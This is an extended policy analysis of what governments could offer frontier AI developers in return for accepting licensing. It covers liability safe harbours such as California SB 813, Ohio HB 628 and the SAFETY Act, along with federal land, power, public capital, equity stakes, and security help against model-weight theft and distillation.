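The final version, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, includes neither the immunity nor the presumption. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organisations, as the certifiers are now called. Developers don't have to hire one, but if a developer is sued, an audit that meets the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Trial lawyers had told the committee in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed good safety standards, so the law probably adds little to a developer's defence.

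Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, has promoted the idea in other states. An Ohio bill, HB 628, would give developers stronger protection than California's presumption would have. According to *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026), the attorney general would license verification organisations, each for specified risks. Developers could choose to have a model verified. If the model then caused an injury of the kind the verifier had checked for, the court would presume that the developer was not liable.

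A victim could have overcome California's proposed presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found persuasive. Under Ohio's bill, the victim would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, that misconduct from a fixed list had caused the injury. The list includes recklessness, misleading the verifier, hiding newly discovered risks and ignoring corrections the verifier ordered. Ordinary carelessness is not on the list, so a careless developer that had been honest with its verifier would usually keep its protection. An Ohio House committee held hearings on the bill in March 2026, but the legislature has not passed it.

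### The SAFETY Act of 2002

Congress has already offered companies legal protection in return for government review. After the attacks of September 2001, it feared that makers of security products would hold them back because a failure during an attack could lead to ruinous lawsuits. It passed the SAFETY Act, which lets a company ask the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to review an anti-terrorism product or service and limit the company's liability if terrorists strike.

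The Act has two levels of protection. Designation, the lower level, restricts the damages victims can recover. For example, victims without physical injuries cannot claim for distress, and courts subtract from awards any compensation victims receive from other sources. Certification, the higher level, adds a defence that can defeat claims altogether, according to *SAFETY Act*, a guide by the consultancy Petrone Risk.

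According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS OKs 1,000th Anti-Terrorism Product Under SAFETY Act*, DHS considers how effective a product is, how much liability its seller faces and whether the seller could deploy it without protection. The last criterion makes sense for any inducement, because the public gains little by rewarding something that would happen anyway. Frontier developers would do badly on it, since they already release their models without immunity.

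Companies have made steady use of the scheme. DHS had made 240 awards by the end of 2008, including 65 that year, according to FCW's *DHS approved 65 technologies under Safety Act* (2009). The total passed 1,000 in the first 15 years, and DHS approved another 75 products and services in 2025. Approval is temporary, and the security programme at Houston's Toyota Center, for example, is protected from June 2025 to July 2030, according to DHS's *Approved Technologies*. A large arena would need security with or without the Act, so the thousandth approval is weaker evidence that the scheme encourages innovation than HSToday suggests.

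The SAFETY Act's only known test in court followed the October 2017 shooting in Las Vegas, when a gunman in the Mandalay Bay hotel killed 58 people at a music festival. MGM Resorts owned both the hotel and the festival. In July 2018 it sued more than 1,000 people who had been at the concert, asking federal courts to declare that it owed them nothing. *MGM Asserts the Las Vegas Shooting Was an Act of Terrorism* (Pashkoff, 2018) explains that MGM relied on its security contractor's designation under the Act.

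The protection applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security declares an attack to be an act of terrorism. The law firm Venable (2018) noted that no mass shooting had yet received that declaration. The courts never decided whether MGM could use the Act. The company announced a settlement of up to $800 million in October 2019 and later dropped its suits. JD Supra reported knowing of no other company that had yet used SAFETY Act approval as a defence in court.

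MGM may have settled for several reasons, including the bad publicity of suing survivors of a massacre. Even so, a company cannot count on immunity that depends on an official's decision after a disaster, especially if public anger might influence that decision.

### What an official could refuse

None of these schemes would let an official stop a company from releasing an AI model or selling a security product. Some would let a reviewer refuse the legal protection, but that gives the reviewer influence only if the company values it.

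| Scheme | Who decides before release | What a refusal costs the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Nobody | Not applicable | In a Senate committee |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Nobody, though a federal agency could test models by agreement | Not applicable | Stalled in May 2026 |
| California SB 813, first version | A private certifier | Near-total immunity | Abandoned |
| California SB 813, as enacted | An auditor, if the developer hires one | Some helpful evidence in court | Law since September 2026 |
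| Ohio HB 628 | A licensed private verifier | A strong presumption against liability | Committee hearings in March 2026 |
| SAFETY Act | DHS | Limits on liability after a terrorist attack | Law since 2002 |

By this test, governments would get only documents from developers under the RISE Act and Illinois's SB 3444. Those documents could still help a hospital compare how two diagnostic systems fail, and the RISE Act limits redaction more strictly than SB 3444 does. But a developer could publish an accurate account of a dangerous model, release the model and keep its immunity.

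Immunity would give the certifier some influence over developers. Suppose that immunity would save a developer $50 million over the life of a model, and that each month of delay costs it $500 million, as in the earlier example. If certification delayed the release by more than about three days, the delay would cost more than the immunity saved, and the developer would do better to release the model without certification. The certifier could therefore insist on cheap improvements but not on a long delay, which a dangerous model might need.

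A government could increase that influence by making lawsuits more threatening to developers without a certificate. In October 2026, a House Democrat proposed a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. If such a bill passed, immunity would be worth more and developers would accept stricter conditions to get it.

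The government could also limit immunity to models it had licensed. The 1986 vaccine law worked much like this, because officials could refuse to license a vaccine. Unlike these AI bills, it included a compensation fund.

### Victims, evidence and lenient certifiers

Critics' most basic objection, that immunity leaves injured people without compensation, applies more to some schemes than to others. Under the RISE Act, a client could still sue the professional who relied on the faulty product, and professionals often carry insurance. After a catastrophe covered by SB 3444, the only defendant besides the developer might be a terrorist with no money, or there might be no other defendant if the model acted by itself.

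Supporters reply that fewer people would be injured. Fathom's co-founder, Andrew Freedman, told Axios' *Bill spotlight* that certified companies would meet a higher standard than the rest of the industry, so the whole system would carry less risk. If he is right, some people would avoid injury, but anyone a certified model did injure would still have a weaker claim. A compensation fund would answer the objection better, though the offer would be less valuable to developers if they paid for the fund.

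Lawsuits also help the public find out what went wrong, because lawyers can demand internal documents and question engineers under oath. An immunity that ends a case early would prevent this. It could also discourage companies from looking for problems. Under the first version of SB 813, only intentional misconduct cancelled the protection, so a company using a certified model had a reason not to investigate it, because intent would be harder to show if the company knew less.

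Ohio's bill partly deals with this by requiring developers to tell their verifier about newly discovered risks or lose their protection. The verifier might then learn of a fault before anyone was hurt, which a court rarely does. But the public would mainly see combined results in the verifier's annual report, and the verifier could redact trade secrets. A victim who suspected the developer had hidden something would need strong evidence, most of which the developer would hold.

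The Judiciary Committee also warned of a race to the bottom among certifiers. Developers paying for a certificate would tend to choose an undemanding organisation, so certifiers would have a reason to lower their standards to win business. The original SB 813 gave the state few ways to prevent this. The attorney general could not change a certifier's plan, and each certifier would audit its own independence. The worst penalty for a bad certifier was losing its designation. Fathom itself hoped to become a certifier and told the committee that only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify.

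The academics and civil society experts who supported the bill argued that independent specialists could update safety standards faster than a government agency. That is an advantage in a field that changes every few months, and later drafts included better safeguards. California's final law forbids verification organisations from accepting payment that depends on the result of an assessment. Ohio's attorney general would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had approved caused serious harm of the kind the verifier was licensed to prevent. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, though the penalty would apply only after someone had been hurt.

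A coalition of consumer and child-safety groups argued that if certification makes AI safer, legislators should simply require it, as they do for other products that can cause substantial harm, instead of offering immunity in return for it. Their argument is strongest where a legislature has the votes to pass such a law. In July 2026, the California Assembly committee noted that several bills had proposed compulsory AI audits but none had become law.

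### The Treasury Secretary's refusal

The Trump administration has rejected immunity from lawsuits for AI companies. On 15 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the government should not give the companies a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for". He said the best way to guarantee safety was to hold developers liable for what they build, and urged both houses of Congress not to consider a waiver.

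The companies' recent request was much narrower than Scott Bessent suggested. Bracken (2026), in *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, traces the dispute to an essay Dario Amodei published days earlier that called on AI companies to slow down. Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while companies worked out voluntary standards. Such a waiver would affect what rivals may discuss under antitrust law, but would not stop an injured person from suing. That spring in Illinois, OpenAI had sought immunity from lawsuits, which Anthropic opposed.

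Bessent repeated his position on CNBC six days later. He said the companies were warning of a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking for a "liability shield". He said it would be good business for them and bad for the American people, and added that the companies "can slow down any time they want to." Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that the 10% figure came from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had described the risk as low and given 10% as the maximum.

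Bessent is right that immunity, like a liability cap, would give developers less reason to be careful. But the threat of lawsuits would do little to deter developers from risking the disaster he was describing, because nobody would be left to sue. It also wouldn't give officials a way to stop a dangerous model before its release.

Bessent's statement does not bind Congress or the states, but it makes a federal safe harbour less likely under this administration. The idea also has critics outside the administration. Public Citizen (2025), a consumer group, told Congress in December 2025 that broad immunity for AI developers was among the "sweeping deregulatory proposals" lawmakers were under pressure to adopt.

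## Computing power, electricity, land and public capital

The Trump administration has ruled out immunity from lawsuits for AI companies, but it has been much more willing to help them build data centres. It has offered federal land, quicker permits and financial support, and has asked for very little control over AI models in return. A government that wanted such control could offer computing power, electricity, land and public capital in exchange.

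| Offer | What a developer could not simply buy | Who would value it most |
|---|---|---|
| Time on public computers | Scientific data from national laboratories | Universities and small developers |
| Sites on federal land | Large tracts where local governments have little say | Companies that towns have turned away |
| Faster permits and grid connections | Federal approvals, and the legal power to move an order up a supplier's queue | Companies with chips but no electricity |
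| Public money | A lender willing to risk losses on unproven power plants | Builders of new kinds of power plant |

### Public computers

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. It directs the Department of Energy to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for research with AI. One of the largest machines announced for those laboratories, Solstice in Illinois, would have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each chip draws up to 1,000 watts, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, so together they would need about 100 megawatts. A private campus planned for Paducah, Kentucky, would have 1.8 gigawatts, about 18 times as much.

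British public machines are smaller. Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. OpenAI reportedly used about 25,000 older, slower chips to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The British government plans to expand its public research computing twentyfold by 2030, but mainly for researchers. Its AI Growth Zones instead offer private builders help with planning permission and access to power.

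A frontier developer would therefore gain little from time on a public computer, and officials seem to recognise this. The Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) asked companies whether they would share their own computers with government researchers, and which of the department's data would help train new models. That data might interest a company building models for science, which can't get all of it elsewhere. Computer time could still make a licence easier to accept for small developers, which have the least money to spend on compliance.

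### Cash and guarantees

Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. It was the largest offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Companies are spending even more on data centres. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion in 2025, and OpenAI and SoftBank announced a $500 billion programme over four years. The Paducah campus would cost more than $100 billion, all of it private money, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). A $1 billion federal grant would cover less than 1% of that.

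Cash keeps its full value to a rich developer, but every dollar it gains costs the public a dollar. In the earlier worked example, a developer that saw no chance of a compulsory licence needed $1.2 billion to accept a licence. Congress could pay that, but the money would go to a company that can raise many times as much from investors.

Guarantees are more promising where private lenders are reluctant to lend. According to IFP, banks avoid financing new kinds of reactor and geothermal plant because nobody can say what the first ones will cost. NuScale, which designs small reactors, had arranged to sell 26% of a planned plant's output to a group of utilities in Utah. When its costs rose, it asked them to buy 80% at a price about 50% higher, and the deal collapsed. A government guarantee might have saved a project like that. However, the largest technology companies can take some of these risks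 themselves, as Amazon did when it invested $500 million in the reactor company X-energy.

Public money would become more valuable to developers if private money ran short. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of the sale, and by 4 December they stood about 45% above it, according to two *Fortune* reports. Investors who change their minds this quickly could also stop paying for data centres. In return for a loan guarantee, developers might then accept conditions they would refuse today, much as banks accepted federal supervision in 1933. But the government would be guaranteeing loans when it was most likely to lose money on them.

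### What a month is worth

Electricity is a small part of the cost of running an AI data centre. IFP put the cost of building one at about $45,000 for each Nvidia H100, a chip that predates Blackwell. That is $11,250 a year over four years, compared with about $552 a year for each chip's electricity. Waiting for power is therefore a much bigger problem for a developer than paying a high price for it.

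On those figures, a one-gigawatt site runs about 1.1 million chips, and leaving them idle for a month would waste roughly $1.1 billion. A 20% discount on the site's electricity would save about $126 million a year, less than the company would gain by switching the chips on four days earlier. If a licence cost the developer $1.2 billion, getting a gigawatt of power five weeks sooner could offset the full cost. This estimate is generous because a company that expects a delay can buy its chips later or use them elsewhere, but it explains why developers care so much about how soon they get power.

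Companies can't easily pay to get electricity sooner. A new transmission line takes ten years on average in the United States, and IFP reports that GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, has sold out beyond 2030. Companies increasingly build their own power plants beside their data centres to avoid waiting for the grid, but these plants also need turbines and permits.

Local voters have made sites scarcer. On 3 November 2026, they decided 41 ballot measures on data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Opponents complained of utility bills, water use and air pollution (Capital B, *Revolting Against Data Centers*, 2026). The votes took place only where people had organised them, so they don't measure national opinion. But a developer that loses one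 may be legally unable to build there at any price.

That makes federal land more attractive, since local governments have limited control over it. SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) reports that the administration is using the land partly to overcome local opposition. The administration can often supply the land cheaply, too. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) reports that the department expects the cleanup of Paducah, a disused uranium enrichment plant, to last until 2065. Few other businesses would therefore want the site.

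Projects on federal land still face obstacles. Kentucky's utility regulator must still approve the Paducah power agreement, and the builders do not expect to finish until 2031. A developer deciding in 2026 whether to accept a licence would place much less value on electricity that might arrive five years later.

### The order of January 2025

President Biden made the closest attempt at this exchange six days before he left office. His executive order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the Defense and Energy Departments each to find at least three federal sites, if possible, for frontier AI data centres. Companies would compete for leases, start building by January 2026 and run at full capacity by the end of 2027. They would also pay for environmental reviews, power lines and eventually clearing the site. Since they would pay market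 rent, the attraction was the site itself and the prospect of quick approvals.

The order required the two departments to write security and testing conditions into the leases, as far as their legal powers and national security allowed. President Trump cancelled it on 23 July 2025 by signing a second order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025).

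| Subject | January 2025 order | July 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Leaseholders follow federal standards for protecting sites, equipment and model weights | No general standard, though security considerations apply on military bases |
| Model testing | Leaseholders sign an agreement to help officials evaluate models | Nothing |
| Investors | Leaseholders report them and exclude any that officials reject on security grounds | Nothing |
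| Government use | Officials get models for national security work on terms no worse than the market's | Nothing |
| Electricity | Companies obtain new clean power to match their use hour by hour | No clean-power rule |
| Money | Companies pay all costs | Possible loans, guarantees, grants and tax incentives |

The testing condition would have required anyone owning or operating a data centre on a federal site to sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. The memorandum would have covered every model developed, modified, run or stored there, so a developer could not have avoided the condition by training a model elsewhere and then running it on the site.

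The testing condition was also weak. It called for "collaborative research and evaluations" but set no standard that a model had to meet and gave officials no power to stop a release. It therefore fell short of the test used for licensing and only made voluntary testing contractual. The security condition was firmer, because leaseholders would have had to follow the standards that officials chose.

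Either condition would have been awkward to enforce through a lease. A reactor stopped when the AEC took back its leased fuel, but a developer that lost its lease could copy its models to another data centre and keep selling them. The government would then have to deal with an empty building and an angry investor. The threat of ending the lease would be stronger against a developer that could not find power elsewhere.

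The order also placed the duties on whoever owned or ran the data centre, which may not be the company that trained the models. This matters more now that investment and energy companies are taking on the sites. Brookfield, the investment firm chosen to develop Paducah, has no frontier model to submit for testing. A government that wanted to control developers through its leases would have to require leaseholders to pass the conditions on to their tenants.

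Companies never had to decide whether the terms were worth accepting, at least at the Energy Department's sites. The January order called for winners by the end of June 2025, but in April the department was still naming 16 possible sites and asking companies for their views. It discussed making leaseholders pay the costs and accept the liabilities, but the lease terms it suggested did not include testing models. Its first invitation to build came on 8 September, in *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025), almost seven weeks after Trump cancelled the January order. The department therefore seems to have signed no lease on Biden's terms. The timetable doesn't show whether the Defense Department, which was to offer its own sites, signed any.

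Trump's stated objection was mainly to diversity and environmental rules rather than testing. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House complained of "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The security and testing conditions were dropped along with those requirements.

### What leaseholders have accepted since

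The July order tells federal agencies to speed up approvals for large data centres and the power plants, chip factories and other works that supply them. A project can qualify in several ways, such as having a sponsor that commits at least $500 million or needing more than 100 megawatts of new power. The order also tells agencies to exempt more of this work from full environmental review, and it presumes that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger that review.

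Several sites have moved forward. By late April 2026, a company had leased about 189 acres at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, a former uranium enrichment site in Piketon, Ohio, according to the Department of Energy's *Environmental Site Assessment (ESA) of Batch 1 Leased Property* (2026). In July, the NNSA (2026), the department's nuclear weapons agency, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt data centre at Savannah River in South Carolina, though this was not yet a final award.

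The demanding conditions the government has set for these projects concern electricity. At Portsmouth, SB Energy, a SoftBank affiliate linked to the leaseholder, agreed to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission equipment, the Department of Energy reports. Amentum's project would include about two gigawatts of its own generation. Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026) describes this as the general federal approach, in which companies get faster permits and access to federal land but must pay for the power and grid upgrades they need.

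These agreements show that companies will promise billions of dollars of extra work for a site that can get electricity, so they might well accept safety conditions that cost much less, such as a security inspection or a model test. They may be less willing to let a government block a model's release, which could cost them far more than a transmission line.

Some federal sites are worth less to developers. The department offered up to 100,000 acres at its Idaho laboratory, but no electricity from its own network, no water rights and no fibre connection, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. A developer there would get land and a quick environmental review but would have to find everything else. The department can also withdraw an offer. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, it asked for proposals and then decided not to accept them, as Pounds reports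 in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. Companies that prepared bids may be more cautious about the next invitation.

### Special compute zones

In early 2025, IFP proposed a more generous exchange than Biden's. The government would create "special compute zones", areas where companies could quickly build groups of data centres with at least five gigawatts of power. It would speed up permits and help finance new kinds of power plant. In return, the companies that built, ran and used the data centres would have to protect them against the most capable attackers, including foreign governments.

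IFP argues that competition leads developers to spend too little on security, even though a theft could harm the whole country. A company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that put the money and time into better models. If only secure projects got fast permits, the careful company would gain time instead of losing it. The federal government has attached conditions to its support before. Companies that took subsidies for chip factories had to promise not to expand certain advanced manufacturing in countries such as China, and officials could reclaim the money if a company broke the terms.

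IFP thought Biden's order offered too little and imposed the wrong conditions. The order opened federal land without a full plan for faster permits, did not address the shortage of gas turbines, and ruled out the gas plants that companies could build soonest. IFP also considered the order's security requirements too weak to stop a capable foreign government.

The proposed remedy relies on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The president could order manufacturers to fill data-centre orders for turbines and transformers first. IFP also suggests that lending under the Act might let the government bypass some environmental reviews and perhaps override local zoning. This is legally uncertain, and IFP acknowledges that skipping environmental review would break with past practice, since projects under the Act have always gone through it.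 A two-year court case would remove most of the inducement's value, because the company wants speed.

A European version, from the think tank CFG, would require every EU country to set up such zones, with common rules on data centres, energy and security. Neither plan would license AI models. A government could add testing to the conditions, but each new condition would make the faster permit less valuable to developers.

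The July order has made the American version harder to carry out because it adopted many of the benefits IFP proposed for companies but few of the conditions. Officials can't easily offer faster permits in exchange for a promise once any project that spends $500 million can get them. They would have to withdraw the faster permits first or offer something better, such as priority for turbines.

### Who pays

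Federal land lets a developer build where a town might have refused, but the neighbours still live with the noise and the gas plant. Some communities want the work. Andy Barr, a Kentucky congressman who lobbied for the Paducah project, said local and state officials strongly supported it. The campus should bring about 8,000 construction jobs but only 600 permanent ones, or roughly one permanent job for every $170 million invested. A town that has just voted against a data centre is unlikely to welcome one on neighbouring federal land.

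Households may also pay more for electricity. Power is such a small part of developers' costs that they can outbid almost anyone for it. The administration has responded with a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which projects supply their own power. The plan at Paducah is to build more generation and storage than the campus needs and send the surplus to the grid, which could lower local prices if the plant opens on time. But turbines are scarce, and if the government moves a data centre to the front of the queue for them, ordinary utilities have to wait longer.

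Offering faster access to power poses a deeper problem for a government worried about AI itself, because it lets a developer train and run more capable models sooner, perhaps before CAISI has worked out how to test them. The government can't treat this as a side effect to manage later, because the time saved is what it is offering the developer. If a licence delays a release by two months but a new site brings the next model forward by six, the public could have less time to prepare than it had before.

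IFP replies that companies will otherwise build in the Gulf states, which offer cheap energy and large sovereign wealth funds, and where American officials would have less influence over security. This is a good argument when a data centre really would go abroad, but a weaker one when it would have been built in the United States anyway. Officials will often struggle to tell the two cases apart, because every applicant has a reason to say it might build abroad.

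The help also favours large companies, because few start-ups can commit $500 million or fill a five-gigawatt site. To limit this, Biden's order asked officials to choose at least one qualified bid from a group of smaller companies and required leaseholders to plan to sell spare computing power to start-ups. Trump's order contains neither provision.

### Government shares in AI companies

In 2026 the discussion of public money reversed, with politicians asking what AI companies could give the government. On 5 June, Trump said the government might take shares in leading developers, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, while Anthropic stayed out of the plan, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right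 in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) notes the unusual agreement between Trump and Sanders.

A month later, the *Financial Times* reported that Sam Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to American public funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). OpenAI hoped to ease political pressure over the risks of its models and over who should share in the profits, according to Wang (2026, *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington*).

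A company that donates shares to the government gives something up, so the donation can't be what the government offers in exchange for accepting licensing. If the government buys new shares instead, the company gets cash, which is a weak incentive for the reasons already given. OpenAI might gain officials' goodwill by donating shares, and the public should worry about how officials would show it.

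*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the conflict between regulating a company and owning part of it. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so a 5% stake would have been worth about $88 billion, more than the company's whole share offering. If officials then refused Anthropic a licence and its shares fell by a fifth, the public fund would lose about $17.5 billion. The AEC's double role as promoter and regulator caused similar trouble, even though it owned no shares in its licensees.

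The conflict can be exaggerated. The federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21%, which gives it a larger interest in these companies' success than a 5% holding would. It would also suffer along with everyone else if a model caused a disaster. But lost tax revenue is spread over many years and hard to trace to one decision, whereas a fall in the share price would be reported the same day. Voters would notice too if the fund paid dividends to every citizen.

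Congress could reduce the danger by giving the shares to a fund with no voting rights and no contact with the regulator. If the government held a stake in every leading developer, which was Altman's idea, officials would have less reason to favour one of them than if it held a stake in OpenAI alone. They would still have a reason to protect all of them from newcomers.

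## Security help and classified information

Security help is one of the few inducements that even a developer able to raise $81 billion from investors can't buy. A government's counterintelligence services can eavesdrop on foreign spy agencies, search intelligence files on job applicants, and intercept messages about plans to bribe a developer's engineers. The developer has no lawful way to do any of this. The government can also share classified information, as the Atomic Energy Commission did through its access permits in the 1950s.

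### Why theft is hard to stop

Running a stolen model is far cheaper than training one. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, and estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. A thief with the weights can also use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

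RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. Some are routine, such as breaking in through outdated software. Others are more typical of states, such as getting a spy hired or seizing a data centre by force. A strong defence against one method gives little protection overall, because the attacker can choose another.

RAND sorts defences into five security levels, according to the attackers each level should stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

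| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication and basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights stored only on servers, and security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Tightly restricted access to weights, and two independent layers of defence |
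| SL4 | Leading state hackers on standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those serving customers, and eight layers |

The leading state hackers can mount more than 100 standard operations a year. They reserve their best people and tools for a handful of top priorities, and a model that could speed up weapons or AI research might well be one of them. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. A year later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reported that no company had reached even SL3, though developers may have improved their security since then.

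The experts RAND consulted agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed sharply about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. If the second group is right, the government would be offering developers protection it can't deliver.

The most detailed plan for SL5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written by a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from frontier developers. It plans for an attack comparable to one that 1,000 experts could mount over several years with up to $1 billion. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The work has to start early because secure buildings and specialised chips take years to produce.

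Under their draft, the weights would be kept in sealed enclaves on a network with no outside connection, with a physical limit on how fast data could leave each enclave. If the limit were one megabyte a second, a thief who got past every other defence would need about 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model, which would give the guards a good chance of noticing. The limit would also hamper the developer, who would have to use encrypted drives to move large amounts of data between enclaves. According to the draft, training one model across distant data centres might become infeasible.

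### What only a government can add

A rich developer could pay for most of that construction, but vetting the people who work inside is harder. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of private vetting. Employees in the top tiers would be interviewed, have their references checked, and accept close monitoring and limits on what they do after leaving. Anyone in the most sensitive areas would need a second person present. In their draft, the researchers call this the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance. They leave open whether an approximation is good enough, and suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers.

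In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Securing model weights would not stop an employee from leaving with knowledge of how to build the next model. According to a later RAND report, such know-how is much harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

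Warnings are probably the cheapest security help a government can add. An agency that learns which supplier a foreign intelligence service has penetrated can save a developer months of searching. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society what AI security most needed. A national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first in importance, and better sharing of information about threats and incidents ranked second. Companies cannot provide that deterrence because they cannot impose sanctions or threaten retaliation. Several of the paper's authors work for a firm that sells security testing to developers and could profit from some of the recommendations, though it does not sell deterrence.

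### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) publicly accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

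The method was distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. CyberScoop reports that the agencies called it the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". Their advisory was specific enough to be useful. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, it listed the models each company had targeted and explained how the companies had disguised their requests.

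Distillation produces an imitation of a model without taking its weights. RAND includes it among the 38 methods, but isolating the network does not prevent it, because the copier uses the model as a customer would. The developer has to spot bad customers among millions of good ones. According to Just Security, Anthropic disclosed in February that three Chinese developers had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which is as many as a busy programmer might send.

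Anthropic had found and publicised those accounts itself, and OpenAI took its own evidence about DeepSeek to a House committee. These disclosures are better evidence than the advisory that developers want help, because they show developers bringing the problem to the government. Agencies can add a view across several companies and intelligence on who is behind the accounts.

It is much less clear that developers would accept a licence to get this help, because they already get it without one. In April the White House said it would share intelligence on distillation with American companies and develop best practices against it, according to New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026). The September advisory was public, so developers could read it without any contact with the government. Demand for this help may also fade. Michael Kratsios, the White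 House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as methods for detecting distillation improved.

### The price of letting the agencies in

The highest levels of security would change working life at an AI company. RAND's Security Level 4 includes occasional tests of employees' integrity, and with government clearances, investigators would also ask about their private lives. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the model weights, while others called such a strict limit unnecessary or impractical. Researchers who can easily find work elsewhere might leave.

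A clearance rule that the NSA is considering for AI research on cryptography would hurt foreign employees most. Like the Commerce Department's restrictions of 12 June, it could shut them out of their own company's work. Companies would have to seek exemptions for their foreign experts or restrict important research to Americans, according to a Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). A developer that recruits worldwide could lose more from such a rule than it gained from the NSA's help.

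A developer would also come to depend on agencies with other interests. If the NSA knows of a flaw in software the developer uses, it may prefer to keep the flaw secret and exploit it abroad. Government experts who help design a company's defences also learn how to get past them. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have used state power against domestic targets. An agency's help does not guarantee safety either, since RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered serious breaches.

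### Protection that is hard to withhold

The public needs the protection more than a company does, which is a bigger difficulty for a government that wants to offer companies security help in exchange for accepting licensing.

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a foreign state will steal a developer's best model, and government help would halve that chance. The theft would cost the developer $2 billion in lost business and do $50 billion of harm to everyone else. These numbers are invented.

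The help is then worth $100 million a year to the developer and $2.5 billion a year to everyone else. The developer's share is a third of the $300 million inducement that the developer in the earlier example needed when it saw a 75% chance of compulsion. If the government withheld its help because the developer refused the licence, the public would lose $25 for every $1 the developer lost. The developer can work this out too, so it would doubt that officials would carry out a threat to withhold help.

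Some conditions would still be believable. An agency can refuse to send classified warnings to a company with no cleared staff and nowhere secure to read them, because the warnings might leak. It can also insist on inspecting the company's defences, because its advice is useless if the company ignores it. Officials would have good reason to enforce these conditions, which keep the help secure and effective. They would find it much harder to justify leaving a model open to theft because its developer had refused to have it tested for biological weapons knowledge.

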